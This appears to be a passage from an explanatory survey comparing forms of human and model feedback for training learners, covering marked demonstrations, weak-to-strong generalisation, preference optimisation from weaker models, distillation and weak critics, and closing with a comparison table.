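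People may also find it easier to describe a problem than to set numbers, and prefer doing so. In *PrioriTouch* (2025), a robot arm touched 11 participants while they sat in a wheelchair or lay on a bed. Ten of them preferred describing a problem with the contact to setting magnitudes, and they found describing less mentally demanding. The researchers consider describing easier but less precise.

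People seem to prefer showing or explaining when they know what they want, but the captioning task is a clear exception. A better interface can also change how much effort a form takes. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts spent 21 minutes comparing groups of attempts with one tool and 21 minutes comparing pairs with another. Comparing groups produced a better policy in seven of the ten sessions. If the tools were equally good, a result at least that favourable to groups would occur about 17% of the time.

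### Adding marks to demonstrations

A teacher can combine forms of feedback so that one makes up for another's weakness. A demonstration shows the learner what to do, but if the recording is poor, it doesn't show which parts to avoid. *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (Poole and Lee, 2026) therefore lets the teacher mark actions in the recordings as good or bad. A bad mark adds to the imitation loss a penalty proportional to the probability the learner gives the marked action. A good mark penalizes all the other actions in the same way.

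Suppose one recording turns left at a junction and another turns right, and the teacher marks the right turn as bad. Behaviour cloning gives each turn a probability of 0.5. With Poole and Lee's usual settings, the loss is

−log p(left) − log p(right) + 2.3 × p(right)

which is smallest when the probability of turning right is 0.27. One mark weakens the bad example without erasing it, and repeated marks have a larger effect.

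They tested the method on a navigation task and three simulated robots that had to keep below a speed limit. Their measure, *misalignment*, is the share of steps that break the intended rule. With the strongest of the imitation methods they tried, the marks reduced misalignment by up to 92% on one navigation route, 67% on another and 98% for a swimming robot. Removing the good marks from the navigation demonstrations made almost no difference, so most of the reduction came from the bad marks.

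Only the navigation marks came from a person. For the robots, software turned each breach of the speed limit into a bad mark, and the researchers used the same breaches to measure misalignment. The 98% figure therefore measures how well the method uses perfect marks. On the navigation task, marking half of the poor recordings worked slightly less well than marking all of them, and marking a fifth hardly helped.

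### When the learner is better than its teacher

A replacement action can harm a learner that already does better than the teacher. For example, if the right steering angle is 1.5 and the learner steers at 1.45, training it on the teacher's angle of 1.3 makes it worse. A direction or comparison could still help if the teacher judges actions better than they perform them. This may be why relative corrections worked in the bicycle experiments that Celemin and colleagues cite, where the teachers could not balance the bicycle themselves.

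Changing the form of feedback doesn't help if the teacher's judgment is wrong. A teacher who believes 1.3 is the right angle will say "steer less" when the learner steers at 1.45, and will prefer 1.3 in a comparison.

A learner can sometimes surpass the teacher it imitates. If the correct steering angle is 1.5 and a teacher steers 1.3 half the time and 1.7 the other half, a policy trained with squared error learns the average, 1.5. The robot learners that beat their language model's program on two tasks also trained on replacement actions. But if the teacher always steers 1.3, more labels only make the learner more certain of the wrong angle.

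Researchers have studied this question in language models under the name *weak-to-strong generalisation*. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment in which a GPT-4-level model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level one. The stronger model recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them, although its training only rewarded matching the weaker model. Common explanations are that the student can represent more than the teacher, or that training is stopped early or constrained so that the student doesn't copy all the teacher's errors.

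Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, found that the student's error can shrink with the square of the teacher's in a simple kind of network. Reducing the teacher's error tenfold would then reduce the student's a hundredfold. Under other conditions, the student gains less or nothing. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that a suitably pretrained student improves at first and then stalls at a level set by its teacher's bias, as the steering example suggests. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a network to predict which of the weak teacher's labels are correct, then trains the student only on the labels that network rates most likely to be correct.

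### The same weak answers, used in two ways

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence for comparisons in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They tested two ways of training a student on pairs of answers from weaker models. One was to imitate the better answer in each pair. The other was *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one without a separate reward model. The student, which had 8 billion parameters, averaged 63.9 on eight tests before training, 56.1 after imitation and 64.5 after DPO.

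The gains were larger with a student that had not had preference training. Geng and colleagues paired answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model with answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter one and assumed that the larger model's answer was better. On GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, the student's score rose from 76.0 to 79.8, although the larger teacher scored 66.2.

Training the student to prefer a 3-billion-parameter model's answers to a 1.5-billion-parameter model's raised its average score on 11 tests from 57.2 to 63.4. Training it instead on preference data from far stronger models raised the average to 63.0. The 3-billion-parameter teacher was about as good as the student overall and much better at advanced maths, so this part of the evidence is less clear-cut.

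The assumption that the larger model gives the better answer agreed with a strong model's judgment in 80.5% of pairs, so it was right on average but often wrong for individual pairs. Not every gap in quality helped, though. Training the student to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that training lowered the probability of both answers, which does harm when both are much better than the student's own.

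In another of their experiments, a model normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. Training it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised the average to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. The comparisons gave the model a direction, toward more headings, but no limit.

### Why two poor teachers can point the right way

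Geng and colleagues proved a version of this result for a classifier that outputs yes or no according to the sign of a weighted sum. Its accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and the ideal ones. For example, if the cosine of that angle is 0.5 for the better teacher, that teacher is correct about 67% of the time. A cosine of 0.3 for the worse teacher gives about 60%, and 0.9 for the student gives about 86%.

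Copying the better teacher would pull the student's weights towards a cosine of 0.5 with the ideal weights. Training the student to prefer that teacher's answers to the other teacher's moves its weights along the difference between the two teachers' weights. If all the weight lists have length 1, the part of this difference in the ideal direction is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which is positive even though both teachers are worse than the student.

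The rest of the difference is the teachers' errors, which do harm only if they point the same way as the student's own error. In this example, the student can still improve if the overlap is below 0.097. For a student with a cosine of 0.99, the limit falls to 0.028, so a better student is easier to mislead. With thousands of weights, unrelated errors hardly overlap, but teachers and students that learned from similar data may share some errors. Training also has to stop before the teachers' errors build up.

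Distillation can use the same idea at every token. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that copying a small teacher also copies its limits, and passes on only the change that reinforcement learning made to that teacher. Suppose this training raised the teacher's probability of "left" from 0.2 to 0.4, while the student already gives "left" 0.6 and "right" 0.4. Copying the teacher would lower the student's probability of "left" to 0.4. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) instead multiplies the student's probabilities by the ratio of two weak models' probabilities. At full strength, the ratio here is 0.4/0.2 for "left" and 0.6/0.8 for "right", which gives 1.2 and 0.3, or 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling to add up to 1.

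*Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) extends a teacher's change further than the teacher went. *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation* (2026) describes an objective that limits the risk of going too far by penalizing movement away from the student's starting point.

These methods get their direction from a known difference between two models, but a person or model that has to judge a stronger learner's answers has a harder task. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four oversight games, including debates between models, in which success fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger. A weak teacher may do better as a critic than as a judge. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model commented on a stronger model's answers without having to solve the problem or give a verdict, and the stronger model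 kept improving over several rounds of training.

### The forms side by side

The table compares the forms for a human teacher. The costs are typical ones, and a good interface can change them.

| Form | What the teacher must know | What it costs | How it usually goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement action or intervention | The right action, or a way out of trouble | Close attention, and physical work with a robot arm | It comes late, or holds back a learner that is already better |
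| Direction | Which way the action should change | A key press, often repeated | The learner stores it as a fixed target, which goes stale |
| Score | How good the behaviour was | Little each time, but the learner needs many | It shifts with the teacher's expectations, or lands on the wrong action |
| Comparison | Which of two attempts is better | Watching both, and many answers if there are many controls | Both attempts are bad, or the teacher can't tell them apart |
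| Advice or criticism in words | What is wrong, and how to say it | A sentence or two | The learner can't connect the words to anything it can change |
| Parameter-level correction | What each parameter does | Very little, if the parameters have clear meanings | It fixes one state and spoils others |
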